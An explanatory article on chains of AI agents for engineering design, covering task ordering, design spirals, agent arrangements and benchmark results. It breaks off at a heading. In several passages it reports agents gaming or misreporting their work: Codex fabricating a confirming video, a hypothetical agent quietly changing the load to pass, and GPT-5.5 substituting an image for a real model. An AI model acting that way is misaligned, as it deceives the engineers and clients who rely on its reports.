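# Chains of AI agents for engineering design: buildings, ships and weapons

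## What design agents are and why they are expected to come next

A design agent is an AI system that does engineering design work by operating software. Engineering design turns a request (a house for a family of five, a ferry for forty cars) into a description exact enough to build from, through written requirements, sketches, calculations, drawings and simulations. Computers have helped with single steps of this work for decades, while people decided which step came next and moved the results from one program to another. A chain of agents would do those tasks too. Many people in the AI industry, and some engineering researchers, expect this to be the next stage of AI. Others who know the technology just as well think agents need about ten more years of work.

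### From a chatbot to a chain

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next actions and carries them out with tools until it has finished a task. A language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers a request by producing likely next words one after another. On its own, it produces only text. A tool is any software that the model can start by writing a command, such as a calculator, a web search, a simulation, or a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which holds the exact geometry of an object. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input.

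A bookshelf shows the difference. Suppose someone wants a pine shelf 900 mm long and 250 mm deep, with a bracket at each end, that will carry 30 kg of books and sag by no more than 3 mm. The textbook formula for the sag is 5WL³/(384EI). Here W is the weight of the books in newtons (about 294), L is the distance between the brackets, E is the stiffness of the wood (about 10,000 newtons per square millimetre for pine) and I is the depth of the board times the cube of its thickness, divided by 12. A board 18 mm thick sags 2.3 mm, which is within the limit, while a 15 mm board sags 4.0 mm.

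A chatbot without tools might answer "use 18 mm". That answer happens to be right, but the chatbot didn't calculate it, and the timber yard may not sell that thickness.

A fixed script, whose steps a programmer has set in advance, does better. One call to the model extracts the load and the length from the request, ordinary code calculates the thickness, and a second call writes the order to the yard. If the yard stocks only 15 mm pine, the script either orders boards the yard doesn't have or stops with an error, because nobody wrote a step for that case.

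An agent gets the same request along with a sag calculator, the yard's stock list and a drawing program. It calculates, looks up the stock, finds only 15 mm boards, calculates again and gets a sag of 4.0 mm, which is too much. It now has to choose a fix that nobody listed beforehand, such as using another wood, shortening the shelf or adding a third bracket in the middle. With the third bracket, each half spans 450 mm and sags about a quarter of a millimetre, even when calculated as a separate board, so the agent draws three brackets and stops. The same freedom would also let the agent wrongly change the load to 20 kg, at which the 15 mm board passes, and report success.

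A chain is a group of agents in which the output of one becomes the input of another. A handover is the file, number or text that one agent passes to the next. For the shelf, one agent might do the sizing, a second the CAD drawing and a third the order. If the first handover gives the thickness but leaves out the third bracket, the second agent will produce a tidy drawing of a shelf that sags 4 mm, and every later agent will work from that drawing.

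### Schmidt's house

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, described a chain for a whole building project at the RAISE Summit, an AI conference in Paris in July 2025. Sadki quotes the passage in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. Schmidt has a house in California and wants to build another. One agent finds the lot, another works out what the rules allow, a third handles the design of the building and the choice of contractor, and a last one "sues the contractor when the house doesn't work". Schmidt then told the audience that the same workflow holds for "every business, every government".

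In a version of the story that The Indian Sun reported the same month, he gave different steps, which were researching land, negotiating the price, handling permits, producing architectural plans, hiring contractors and monitoring the site, where an agent checks progress from photographs. He said AI agents could do all of these steps in the coming year.

In an April 2025 TED talk, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt described an agent simply as something with a memory that takes input and gives output in ordinary language. Because one agent's output has the same form as the next one's input, you can "concatenate them together". He expects computers to eventually run all business processes.

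The Paris list divides the work sensibly, because building projects already split into these jobs and each specialist works largely from documents that another has prepared. But the procedure is too linear. The planning rules affect which lot is worth buying, and the design affects the cost, which may send the buyer back to look for a cheaper lot. Engineers call this coupling, which means that two decisions each depend on the other, so neither can be settled first. If the agents choose a lot and never revisit that choice, the buyer can end up with land on which the wanted house is illegal. The list also lacks an agent to check the drawings before the contractor starts, although it includes one for suing over a bad house.

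### Why agents look like the next step

Design agents are expected to come next partly because current models can work through a plan, operate software and keep notes between steps, whereas first-generation chatbots only answered prompts and retained nothing. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Schmidt pointed to the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. He said a firm can use it to connect its databases, describe the tasks it wants done and have a language model write the code that links them, work that a whole industry of software suppliers used to do.

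A story Schmidt told in March 2026 shows how far this had gone in programming. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), a programmer at a start-up writes a specification of what he wants and a test that scores the result, then starts the system at seven in the evening. It finishes around four in the morning, while he sleeps. Schmidt reckoned that the same work would once have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google. This is a single anecdote, and Schmidt has money in the field; in the same conversation he mentioned starting a data-centre company. He also said that the method depends on someone being able to define the evaluation function, the test that distinguishes a good result from a bad one. Much of engineering has such tests, such as whether a beam carries its load or a pipe clears the wall. It is harder to test whether a floor plan is pleasant to live in, or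 whether the client asked for the right building in the first place.

Another argument for design agents is based on how firms spend their time. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, reports that Schmidt recalled sitting in meetings twelve hours a day to coordinate teams, and that he thinks AI could eliminate the need for thousands of "glue people", employees whose job is to coordinate other employees. If most of a firm's work is process, then agents that only pass documents along correctly would already be very valuable, even if they never had an original idea. This argument explains why companies want agents, but it is weaker evidence that agents can do the job, since a good coordinator also notices when two documents disagree, which takes some understanding of both.

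Engineering looks especially suitable because its work is already divided into roles that exchange documents, an arrangement software developers have begun to copy. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from a November 2026 event where Clement Pang presented Intent, an open-source system for running many agents at once. Pang advised organising agents like a company of specialists. One agent questions the user until it has a specification, and a second only criticises that specification. The system stores the work as a graph that shows which tasks must be finished before others can start. Not having seen the earlier discussion helps reviewing agents, which regularly spot an option that the first agent missed. All of this comes from software, though, where trying out a design takes a few seconds of computing.

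### Intelligent Design 4.0

*Intelligent Design 4.0* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that agents come next in engineering itself. "Intelligent design" here means the use of AI in engineering design, not the religious doctrine. The five researchers, all at City University of Hong Kong, divide the field's history into four stages.

| Stage | What does the work | Example | What people still do |
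|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1980s and 1990s) | Expert rules and stored cases | KRITIK, which retrieved and reorganised knowledge from earlier designs | Write and maintain the rules |
| 2.0 | Machine-learning models, each trained for one task | Networks that generate new wheels, bicycles or aerofoils | Assemble a data set for each task |
| 3.0 | Large general-purpose models, including language models | AutoTRIZ, which leads a language model through an established method of invention | Break up the job and coordinate the pieces |
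| 4.0 | Teams of agents | One agent for each phase of a design | Set the task, receive designs, give feedback |

The step from 3.0 to 4.0 is the one that matters here. A language model can already draft requirements, suggest concepts or write the commands for a CAD drawing, but each of these covers only one or a few phases of design, and an engineer has to connect them. Jiang and colleagues propose having five agents do this instead, following a standard textbook sequence. The first turns the client's wishes into goals and constraints. The second proposes concepts, and the third develops a chosen concept into an overall layout. The fourth produces the detailed, manufacturable geometry. The fifth improves the result against several objectives, and can send the work back as far as the concept stage if the problem began there. All five share a memory and can call on helper agents for web searches,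 databases and CAD. This is a better model of design than Schmidt's row of specialists because work can return to an earlier stage.

It is a proposal, however, and the paper does not test the full system. The supporting evidence comes from prototypes that other groups built for parts of the job. One team of agents wrote CAD scripts that nearly always ran. Another described an early-stage design in more detail than a simpler pair of agents did. A third project went furthest and, with little direct human input, produced an autonomous vessel.

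Jiang and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Good design data is scarce and mostly held privately by companies. The data researchers can get is often synthetic and rarely records how a design changed on the way to its final form, which an agent would need to learn from. The underlying models also lack accurate knowledge of fields such as heat transfer and nonlinear mechanics. Current multi-agent systems for design often follow a rigidly defined workflow, which by the definitions above makes them closer to the fixed script than to the agent that found the third bracket. Jiang and colleagues also raise the possibility that a single, stronger model could one day run the whole process, in which case teams of agents would be a passing phase. The four stages are a fair account of the field's development so far, but they don't establish that the fourth will work.

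### The doubts

The best-known sceptic about timing is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He was answering a slogan used by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy uses agent tools such as Claude and Codex, but Fortune (2025) reported his complaints that agents lack intelligence, cope poorly with anything besides text, can't operate a computer well and don't learn on the job: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected it to take about a decade to work through these problems.

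Karpathy had a demanding standard in mind. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy's agent is something like an employee or intern you would hire. Willison prefers another definition, and had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. The two forecasts are largely about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A program that sizes shelves overnight can be a good agent without being anything like an employee.

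Agents can also misreport their results, which may be a worse problem for design. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and reported a test that confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one that showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. The agent had faked this result by building an artificial browser environment, which Luu discovered only by repeating the test by hand. An engineer who asks an agent to show that a beam is strong enough faces the same danger, since a picture of a stress simulation proves no more than a screen recording does. Luu nevertheless responded by using agents much more.

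Agents working in groups create additional problems. Kaur's *In the AI industry, ‘agentic’ takes on a life of its own* describes a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed entirely with agents. He joked to them that their conversation sounded like the beginnings of a company retreat, and when he came back they had exchanged more than a hundred messages planning it. In the March 2026 conversation, Schmidt said he had always worried that combining agents, especially from incompatible suppliers, would have unpredictable effects.

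Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objects on other grounds, arguing that laboratories should stop developing AI that acts on its own because it is dangerous. Schmidt replied at TED that the concerns are legitimate but that stopping doesn't work in a globally competitive market, so the task is to set guardrails and keep agents observable. Their dispute is about whether agents should come next, so it doesn't affect the forecast that they will.

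### How the forecasts have fared

As of December 2026, the dates for some of these predictions have passed. Schmidt made the earliest of them in a 2024 talk at Stanford, transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*. He expected models that take in very long texts, agents, and systems that turn instructions into actions within the next year. He was about right for programming, since Karpathy was using such agents by the autumn of 2025.

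SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports Schmidt's next, bolder forecast, from 2025. The forecast has held up well in places for writing code, but not for replacing programmers. In November 2026, *Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (Sapunov, 2026) described a company where no one writes code by hand. But Schmidt said in March 2026 that programmers were becoming directors of a programming system, that people still had to control these systems, and that the best programmers would become more valuable. At Luu's company, a person still reviews each fix that the agents propose.

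The forecast about the house is harder to judge. "Could be done by agents" is a loose test, which a chain that drafts a permit application for an architect to rewrite would arguably pass. On a strict reading, agents would have to carry a project from the search for land to the finished building. Neither account names a house built this way, and the year the forecast covered is almost over. The wider forecast is also behind schedule. In March 2026 Schmidt said the consensus in San Francisco was that agents would take over everything that year, and added that the science for completely human-like agents did not yet exist. In October he was still describing the "glue people" as jobs that AI could remove.

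Karpathy's decade runs to about 2035, so it is too early to judge his forecast. His remark that agents "just don't work" now looks wrong for software, where people leave them running overnight and ship what they make. His complaint about memory holds up better. A year later, Pang's agents keep their specification in a shared space outside the model, where they can search and edit it. When a long-running agent has filled up the text it can hold at once, it passes its information to a new agent and stops. This is also a handover, and it would hardly be needed if the model remembered what people told it.

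## Dividing a design job among agents

Before a chain can start, a person or a coordinating agent has to decide what each agent will do and in what order. A coordinating agent also assigns the work to the other agents and assembles their results. The work on a house can be divided roughly by building trade. Most designs take more thought to divide, mainly because of the coupling that Schmidt's row of agents did not account for.

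### Listing and ordering the tasks

The planner starts from what the finished design must contain, groups those decisions into tasks, and writes down what each task needs and produces. If no task produces something that another one needs, it has to come from the client, or else a task is missing. If nobody needs a task's product, it's either part of the final delivery or a waste of time. For the early design of a ferry for forty cars, the list might look like this:

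| Task | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Deck | Number of cars (from the client) | Length and breadth of the car deck |
| Hull | Deck size, total weight | Hull shape |
| Engine | Hull shape, speed (from the client) | Engine power and weight |
| Weight | Hull shape, engine weight, weight of the cars (from the client) | Total weight |

A design structure matrix puts the same information in a grid. Don Steward coined the name in the 1960s. Every task has a row and a column, and a mark means that the task in the row needs something from the task in the column.

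| | Deck | Hull | Engine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deck** | | | | |
| **Hull** | X | | | X |
| **Engine** | | X | | |
| **Weight** | | X | X | |

If the agents work through the tasks in this order, the marks below the diagonal cause no trouble, because the earlier task has already finished. A mark above the diagonal, called feedback, means that a task needs a result that doesn't exist yet. There is one here, because the hull needs the total weight. In the reverse order, four of the five marks would be feedback. *Reading a DSM* warns that many sources swap the rows and columns, which puts feedback below the diagonal, so an agent that assumed the wrong convention would plan the tasks in reverse order.

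To find a good order, the planner moves tasks that need nothing from the others to the front, then looks for loops in what remains. The deck goes first, and the hull, engine and weight form a loop that no reordering will remove. A short conventional program can find such loops even among thousands of tasks, so a language model doesn't have to. According to *Sequencing a DSM*, reordering is very unlikely to remove all the feedback marks from a complex engineering system, so the planner tries to move them close to the diagonal. Fewer tasks then have to run again when a late result arrives.

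A loop has to start from a guess. *Tearing a DSM* describes how to pick it. The planner chooses which feedback marks to ignore at first, and these become the starting assumptions. The ferry's agents need to guess only one number, the total weight, if their loop starts with the hull, but they have to guess a whole hull shape if it starts with the engine.

A language model can also help to draw up the matrix. Koh (2023), in *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix*, tried this on a diesel engine and reproduced 357 of 462 published entries, or 77.3%. The score is a bit less impressive if blanks count as entries, and they probably do, since 462 is 22 × 21, the number of off-diagonal cells in a matrix of 22 components. Newer models may well do better, but a missing mark is still more dangerous than a superfluous one, which only adds an unnecessary handover. Without the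 mark that connects the hull to the weight, for example, the ferry would look like a one-way chain.

### Why a one-way chain fails

Suppose the ferry's agents work as a one-way chain. The hull agent guesses a total weight of 1,500 tonnes and draws a hull for it. The engine agent picks an engine to suit. The weight agent then adds everything up and gets 1,787 tonnes. Each agent has done its task correctly, but the ferry would float deeper than the hull agent intended, and the engine would be too weak.

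No agent can hand work back to the hull agent, so the weight agent can only report the discrepancy to whoever reads the final output or finish without mentioning it. A more capable model in any of the four positions wouldn't help much, because the fault is in how the agents are arranged.

Human teams are familiar with iteration, which Roemer and Eppinger (2002), in lecture slides from MIT, define as "the repetition of tasks due to new information." They list ignoring iteration among the faults of classical project charts. *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* notes that iteration brings extra communication and negotiation, which lengthen the project.

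### The design spiral

Naval architects usually picture this repetition as a design spiral, which J. Harvey Evans published in *Basic design concepts* (1959). The designer goes round a circle of topics, settling each one roughly, then goes round again with better numbers, moving closer to the centre each time. A modern version in Maritime Reporter (2021) has nine topics: mission, size, weight, performance, structures, regulation, human factors, construction cost and operating cost. Marine Link's *Eye on Design* (2021) says that design isn't truly a spiral, but that naval architects use the idea as a reminder that all the pieces of a ship interact.

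An invented example shows the spiral with only one number going round. A ship's displacement D is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the loaded ship. Suppose that

D = 1000 + 0.35D + 2D^(2/3) tonnes.

The 1,000 tonnes are cargo and other fixed weights. The hull's weight is 35% of the displacement. The last term is the weight of the engine and fuel, which depends on drag. Drag depends roughly on the hull's surface area, which grows as the two-thirds power of volume.

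D appears on both sides of the equation, so the designer starts with a guess and calculates a new value. A guess of 1,500 tonnes gives 1,000 + 525 + 262, or about 1,787. Putting 1,787 back in gives 1,920, and further passes give 1,981, 2,009, 2,021 and 2,027. The values converge on about 2,032 tonnes. Six passes come within 0.5% of that, while a one-way chain would have stopped at 1,787, 12% too low.

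The loop converges because each pass shrinks the error. Near the answer, one more tonne on the right-hand side adds 0.35 + (4/3)D^(-1/3) tonnes to the result, which is about 0.46. An error of 100 tonnes therefore becomes 46, then 21, then 10. A loop like this settles if that factor lies between −1 and 1 near the answer and the first guess is close enough. The same factor explains why adding weight to a ship has such a large effect. If the client adds 100 tonnes of cargo, the ship ends up about 183 tonnes heavier, because the extra cargo needs more hull and engine, which in turn need more hull and engine.

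With a factor above 1, the loop diverges. If the hull took 105% of the displacement instead of 35%, every pass would return a heavier ship, and no ship would satisfy the equation. The agents should then go back to the client, since more passes can't help. A factor below −1 also makes the loop diverge, but a solution may still exist. With a factor of −1.5, an error of 10 tonnes becomes −15, then 22.5, as the agents keep overcorrecting. They can fix this by moving only halfway to each new value, which cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size on each pass.

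Experience also reduces the number of passes. Maritime Reporter notes that designers who know a ship type can often start in the middle of the spiral and finish in two trips. In the example, someone who has seen similar ships might start from 2,000 tonnes and get within 0.5% in two passes. An agent without that experience can estimate the final figure from the first two corrections, which are 287 and 133 tonnes, a ratio of 0.463. If later corrections keep shrinking at that rate, those after the first pass add up to 133/(1 − 0.463), or 248 tonnes, which predicts a final figure of 2,035 tonnes. This estimate is closer than the result of the sixth pass, and skipping passes matters when each one is an overnight simulation.

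Designers have also developed alternatives to repeating the design cycle. *Design methodology state-of-the-art report* describes one, set-based design, in which designers generate and analyse many designs and keep one or a few. This suits agents, which can work on many candidates at once.

### Four ways to arrange the agents

**One agent with many tools** does every task itself. For the ferry, it would calculate the hull, engine and weight in turn, then repeat the cycle, with access to all the numbers throughout. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns teams into single agents by giving one model each specialist's instructions as a selectable skill. The single agent comes close to the team's performance with far less text and waiting. Beyond a certain number of skills, however, it starts to pick the wrong one, mainly because some skills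 are similar. It would be more likely to confuse separate beam calculators for steel, timber and concrete than a beam calculator, a drawing program and a price list.

**A one-way chain** suits work that doesn't need to return to earlier steps. It's easy to follow, and people can inspect each handover. In *Multi-Agent LLM Architecture for Systems Engineering Automation*, Padubrin, Kulzer and Guerocak (2026) built one for automotive software that goes from requirements to code and tests, with checkpoints where an engineer can approve, reject or modify the intermediate result. The review *Multi-agent systems for chemical engineering* (2025) finds that fixed workflows simplify how agents interact but limit iterative refinement and the handling of unusual cases.

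**A coordinating agent with specialists** can fix this because it can send a result back to any specialist. But it has to detect when a result should go back, and its only information about a specialist's work comes from handovers.

**Agents that negotiate as equals** exchange proposals and criticism until they agree. This can bring out objections that a coordinator would miss, but the agents can also agree on an inconsistent design. If the hull agent insists on 1,500 tonnes and the weight agent on 1,787, they might settle on 1,650, but a ship designed for 1,650 tonnes would weigh 1,857 tonnes. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports from earlier work that the gains from debate depend heavily on how the team is set up and communicates.

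### Engineering.ai, a chief engineer with specialists

In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a coordinating agent, called the chief engineer, and four specialist agents for aerodynamics, acoustics, structures and optimisation. All five run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chief engineer splits the request into tasks, puts them in order and tells each specialist which files to read. For example, the aerodynamics agent saves the forces on a wing in a file, which the structures agent loads into its strength calculation. A person can open the files afterwards and trace where a number came from.

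The test case was a light, quiet aluminium wing for a small drone, 200 mm long and 100 mm from front to back. The chief engineer searched the literature, chose four standard wing profiles and planned twelve airflow simulations. The acoustics agent estimated the noise in each case. The chief engineer then picked the profile with the highest lift-to-drag ratio, 28.9. The structures agent calculated stress and weight for 432 internal layouts, varying the skin thickness and the size and number of stiffeners. The optimisation agent used these results to train a surrogate model, a fast approximation of slow simulations, and searched it for better layouts that fell between the 432 already tested. The process took two to three hours, and all the structural runs finished without human help.

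That's a real achievement in getting programs to work together, but the engineering decisions are less convincing. In the table of twelve simulations, no two profiles share the same speed and angle, so the winner's lead may be partly due to its test conditions. At each speed, the noise estimates for all four profiles were identical to a tenth of a decibel, whatever the angle. Xu and colleagues call this a remarkable finding, but it could also mean that the differences in airflow never reached the noise calculation, which a good chief engineer would have checked. The final design has a predicted stress of 224 megapascals, compared with 274 for the best of the 432, but the uncertainty on the prediction is 51, about as large as the improvement.

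Work also flows mostly one way. Air loads go to the structures agent, but the bending of the wing doesn't go back to the aerodynamics agent. This is fine for a stubby metal wing, but a long, flexible wing changes shape under load, which changes the load, so the chain would need a loop between the two agents. Xu and colleagues say they deliberately chose an explicit order of steps, giving up some adaptability for reproducible results. They didn't run the same job with a single agent, so the case can't show whether the four specialists were worth having.

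Companies are trying similar arrangements. *Design Patterns for Compound Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Engineering* (2026) describes an industrial assistant in which reasoning agents direct tool-using agents that analyse simulation results and look up materials.

### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The researchers used nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget. They tested the single agent, the coordinated team, the team of equals and two other arrangements: agents that worked separately and had their answers merged, and a hybrid of coordination and direct talk. The table gives the single agent's success rate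 and the relative change with a team, for five of the six kinds of task.

| Task | One agent | Coordinated team | Team of equals | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
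| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |

On the remaining task, operating a computer by typed commands, the coordinated team did 19.2% worse than one agent. Teams averaged 0.3% worse across all tests, but their results varied widely.

The logs show the reasons for the extremes. In the financial task, one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. In the coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the last agent did useful work.

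Design includes both parallel and sequential work. Once the shape of a wing is fixed, different agents can assess its strength, noise and cost at the same time. Choosing the shape is more like the Minecraft task, because each choice changes the requirements for the next.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to make things worse when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of attempts. This is only a rule of thumb, because the team of equals on office work is an exception and the effect weakens in their stricter statistical test. If it holds, there will be fewer reasons to use a team as models improve. The single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the coordinated team. None of the tasks was engineering design, and each attempt was limited to about 4,800 tokens, far fewer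 than an agent uses when it works overnight.

The best number of agents depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues estimate that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best team size for building web applications at about eight, measured by tokens used per agent, although total token use kept growing with larger teams.

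There's also a theoretical argument for using a single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M a message that an agent writes from C for another agent. M comes entirely from C, so it can't contain more information about Y than C does. In symbols, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a single agent with access to everything can do at least as well as the team. But the proof assumes the agent makes perfect use of C. Real models overlook things in long texts, so a short, clear handover may serve them better than the full record.

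There is less direct evidence from engineering. *Agentic Large Language Models for Conceptual Systems Engineering and Design* (Massoudi and Fuge, 2025) compared a team with nine roles to a pair of agents, one proposing designs and the other criticising them. Both had to divide a solar-powered water filter into parts and write a small simulation program for each part. The 60 runs covered two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), three settings for randomness and five repeats.

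In the pair's best setting, all its programs ran, while the team's best average was 49%. But the test only checked that a program started without an error, and in that setting the pair's whole design was a single part, finished in 39 seconds. With the stronger model, the team divided the filter into five or six parts on average. Its best design had eight, including the pump, battery and sensors, and the pair's best had four. Neither was good engineering. The team's design omitted the removal of microbes, and its solar calculation left out the area of the panel. The experiment suggests that more roles produce more detail, at least with these small and now old models. It didn't include a run with one agent, so there is no comparison with working alone.

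In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did include a single agent in their tests. They set 44 problems involving beams, trusses and frames, and counted how many runs ended with a design that passed checks based on Chinese building codes.

| Arrangement | Designs that passed |
|---|---|
| Language model with one prompt, no tools | 56.8% |
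| One agent with all the tools | 56.8% |
| One-way chain of five agents | 56.8% |
| The same five agents with a feedback loop | 98.6% |

In Luo and colleagues' study, adding four agents made no difference by itself. The improvement came from a feedback loop. When a structural calculation shows, say, that a beam bends 21% too much, the design agent receives that figure and an instruction to make the beam deeper or the material stronger. No trusses or frames passed without the loop, whereas all the trusses and 93% of the frames passed with it, and the designs used about 6% less material on average. The frames that still failed had a poor basic layout, which the loop couldn't fix because it changed only the sizes of the members. The study never tested a single agent with the loop, so it provides strong evidence that feedback helps but almost no evidence about the value of using several agents.

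*Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) has a similar gap. Its team of agents needed fewer rounds than a single model to reach an acceptable CAD part. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team needed 4.5 rounds and the single model needed 13.0. The physics feedback again seems to matter a lot. With Claude Opus 4.5, 72.7% of parts had a sensible safety margin when the agents received stress calculations, compared with 14.3% when they didn't.

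### When one agent is the better choice

On this evidence, a single agent should be the default for a tightly coupled design that fits into what one model can read at once. It has every number available, can iterate on the design without writing handovers, and costs less. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), one agent using typed commands completed 78.7% of office-software tasks with the stronger model, at $1.22 per task. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cost more for practically the same success rate, although it helped weaker models a little.

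A single agent can also handle a heavily coupled design. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that reshaped a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 CAD values. With only fifteen simulations, it couldn't test the values one by one, so it gave whole families of bends in the mesh the same shape and corrected individual bends only at the end. The score it was trying to minimise fell by a third, for $19 of model use, and the gain held up in a more detailed simulation. Dividing the bends among specialist agents would have made it harder to treat them as families.

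A team makes sense when the matrix falls into blocks with few marks between them, when there is too much material for one model to read, or when a single agent keeps confusing similar tools. A separate reviewer can also be worth adding because, as Pang noted, it hasn't seen the earlier discussion. For the ferry, one agent should handle the hull, engine and weight together until the displacement settles. The wiring, passenger cabin and cost estimate can then go to separate agents, as long as any of them can reopen the loop if, for example, the cabin turns out 50 tonnes too heavy.

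## The skills the agents need and how they score

Dividing the ferry job sensibly only helps if each agent can do its share. Design agents need five skills: turning a vague brief into measurable requirements, producing valid geometry, operating engineering software, judging whether a physical result is plausible, and staying on course through long work. Researchers have plenty of data on long software tasks and some on engineering problems with exact specifications, but very little on interpreting a brief, even though everything later in the chain depends on it.

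### Turning a brief into requirements

Clients rarely ask for anything measurable. Suppose a family wants a house that is "warm and not too dark". An agent can't test a drawing against that, so it has to choose quantities and limits, perhaps at most 50 kilowatt-hours of heating per square metre per year and living-room windows with at least a fifth of the floor's area. It should also record which numbers came from the client and which it made up. Otherwise its guess about the windows will look like a fixed requirement to the next agent.

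This kind of failure is hard to spot because the finished design may meet every requirement on the list. A large window facing the neighbour's wall satisfies the rule about window area, but the room is still dark. A requirement can also be missing altogether, as when Massoudi and Fuge's agents designed a water filter that didn't remove microbes.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation*, gave this step its own agents. Their system has four modules, for specification, quantification, a surrogate model and a prototype. It did better than a language model that could look up reference material, and each module contributed to the result. They scored it by pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes. This is a generous measure, since a system that succeeds on only 20% of independent attempts would score 89%. It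 suits problems where a program can pick out the good attempt, but when the brief is vague, only the client can say which of ten interpretations is right.

The Remote Labor Index is a large test built from real freelance commissions. It leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, so it can't show whether agents know when to ask a question, as a human designer would.

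### Producing valid geometry

A CAD program typically stores a solid object as a set of faces joined along their edges. The faces must close up completely without cutting through each other. If an agent puts one corner a tenth of a millimetre out of place, it may leave a gap too small to see on the screen. The program then can't determine which side of the faces is the inside of the part, so it can't calculate the weight or prepare a simulation. Software can find such gaps automatically. It's harder to catch a shape that is valid but wrong, such as a bracket with its hole on the wrong side or a part that the chosen machine can't make.

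A prototype from July 2026 deals with parts that a 3D printer can't make well. Common desktop printers lay down beads of melted plastic in layers. If each bead is 0.4 mm wide and each layer is 0.2 mm high, a bead in a wall that leans 45 degrees from the vertical sticks out 0.2 mm beyond the one below, so half of it has support. At 60 degrees it sticks out 0.35 mm, so almost all of it is unsupported and it droops. Slicers, the programs that cut a model into printable layers, can flag these overhangs but can't change the shape.

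The prototype reads the exact geometry of a part, flags surfaces that overhang by more than 45 degrees and maps which faces touch each other. A neural network trained on 59,665 parts can add labels for features such as holes and slots. An agent running on Claude Sonnet then recommends a correction, such as turning the part over or replacing a sharp ledge with a slope or curve. GPT-4o checks pictures of the corrected part to confirm that its geometry is still intact. The user receives a new CAD file and a report.

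The developers' test case was one birdhouse. The system found the overhangs, chose suitable remedies and proposed physically valid corrections. This shows that the pieces can work together on a simple shape, but one test is almost no evidence of how often they do. A system that fails on four parts in five would still pass a single test one time in five. A birdhouse is also an easy case, because it carries hardly any load and doesn't have to fit anything else. Turning a ledge into a slope does it no harm, but the same change to a bracket could remove the surface that a bolt head sits on, and the part might still look fine in a picture.

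Product design requires more than a printable shape. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a Remote Labor Index commission to replace the emerald-cut stone in an existing engagement ring with a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client wants a new 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, made a much better ring than earlier models. On closer inspection, the ring was still unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

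### Operating engineering software

Agents can operate a program by writing commands or by using its graphical interface. Some CAD programs can build an entire part from a written script, which suits a language model. If a function is available only through menus, the agent has to take a screenshot, decide where to click, and take another screenshot to see what happened.

When the Remote Labor Index was launched in 2025, 17.6% of the tested agents' failed projects had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, according to Scale Labs. Agents now get much better tools. For the latest tests, the Center for AI Safety gave them a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, including the CAD programs FreeCAD and OpenSCAD, and up to 24 hours per project. It still lists operating such applications among agents' weakest skills.

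An agent that can't get a program to produce the right result may also bypass the program. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture could have approved a bathroom that the agent hadn't designed.

### Judging whether a result is plausible

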